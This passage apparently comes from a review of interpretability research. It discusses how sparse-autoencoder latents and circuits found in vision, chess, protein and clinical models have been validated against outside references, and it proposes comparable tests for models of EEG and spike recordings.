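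In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later trained SAEs on the same network and found curve detectors at angles the known neurons didn't cover, so the original circuit was real but incomplete. The gap was noticeable because curves vary continuously by angle. Grating orientation provides a similar scale for the visual cortex, but nobody has a comparable one for most EEG patterns.

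Chess offers an even clearer reference, because the rules and strong chess programs show which moves are good. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela Chess Zero that chooses a move without searching through possible games. They patched activations one square at a time and found that, in many positions, patching the square Leela would move to on its next turn had an unusually large effect on its choice of the current move. A probe also predicted that future move with 92% accuracy in positions with one clear best line.

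The patching result matters more than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the network uses information about the future move. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although the result depended strongly on the position. An equivalent test in a brain decoder might measure whether activations that encode a monkey's next movement affect the prediction of its current one, using the monkey's actual next movement as the reference.

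The ESMFold circuit connects latents at different depths. Liu and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of each earlier latent on later ones, then removed the earlier latents from the running model. The later latents changed 1.42 times as much as they did after control edits matched for size and direction. The difference supports the proposed connections but is modest.

They also judged whether each connection made biochemical sense, and about 73% did. For example, one connection runs from a latent for the amino acid leucine to one for contacts between distant parts of the protein. Leucine tends to be buried inside a protein, where such contacts are common. They rejected a connection from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, because only cysteine forms those bonds.

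The 73% figure is hard to judge without testing random pairs of latent names in the same way. Many of the names involve contact or burial, so people may often think of a reason for a connection. A rejected connection could also be real if the latents have the wrong names or ESMFold uses a statistical shortcut that makes no biochemical sense.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* traces circuits in a model of electronic patient records. It describes single latents that match known syndromes and uses activation patching to study how simpler latents in earlier layers contribute to them. The latents also aligned with diagnosis groups kept separate from the analysis. As with proteins, researchers could check a latent's name separately from its proposed circuit, so the name could be right even if the circuit was wrong.

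### Finding references for brain recordings

EEG and spike recordings have no equivalent of the large protein and gene databases, and the labels they do have cover only a small share of what a model could represent. Some of the other checks would be easier to copy:

| Check outside the model | What it found | Closest equivalent for brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Turning down genes (Kendiukhov) | Latents matched known targets for 3 of 48 genes | Silencing neurons, or giving a drug with known effects |
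| Source of each diagnosis (Antal and colleagues) | Confirmed the 1 July artefact | Hospital, equipment and recording date |
| Genetic data (Antal and colleagues) | Supported the psoriasis label | A signal the model never received, such as eye tracking |
| Simulated hidden causes (Schuster) | Latents recovered only the most direct causes | Simulated EEG with known sources |
| Cardiologists' labels from another collection (Duan and colleagues) | Many of the same conditions reappeared | Expert labels from another hospital |

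Another option is to ask experts to rate the latents. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, trained SAEs on models of intensive-care records. Four clinicians rated the latents for medical plausibility, and the average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40. Neurologists could do the same for EEG latents. But a plausible pattern may still have the wrong name, and experts could reject a real pattern because they have never seen it. It would be more informative to hide the proposed name, mix in recordings where the latent was inactive, and ask the experts to pick out those where it was active.

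Changing the brain's state would be a stronger test of what a latent represents than asking for opinions. A supposed alpha latent, for example, should become more active when new participants close their eyes. Researchers could then compare periods with similar alpha power when the eyes are open and closed, to check that the latent isn't detecting eye closure. For a latent with no familiar name, before making the recordings they could write down which drug, stimulus or task should change its activity.
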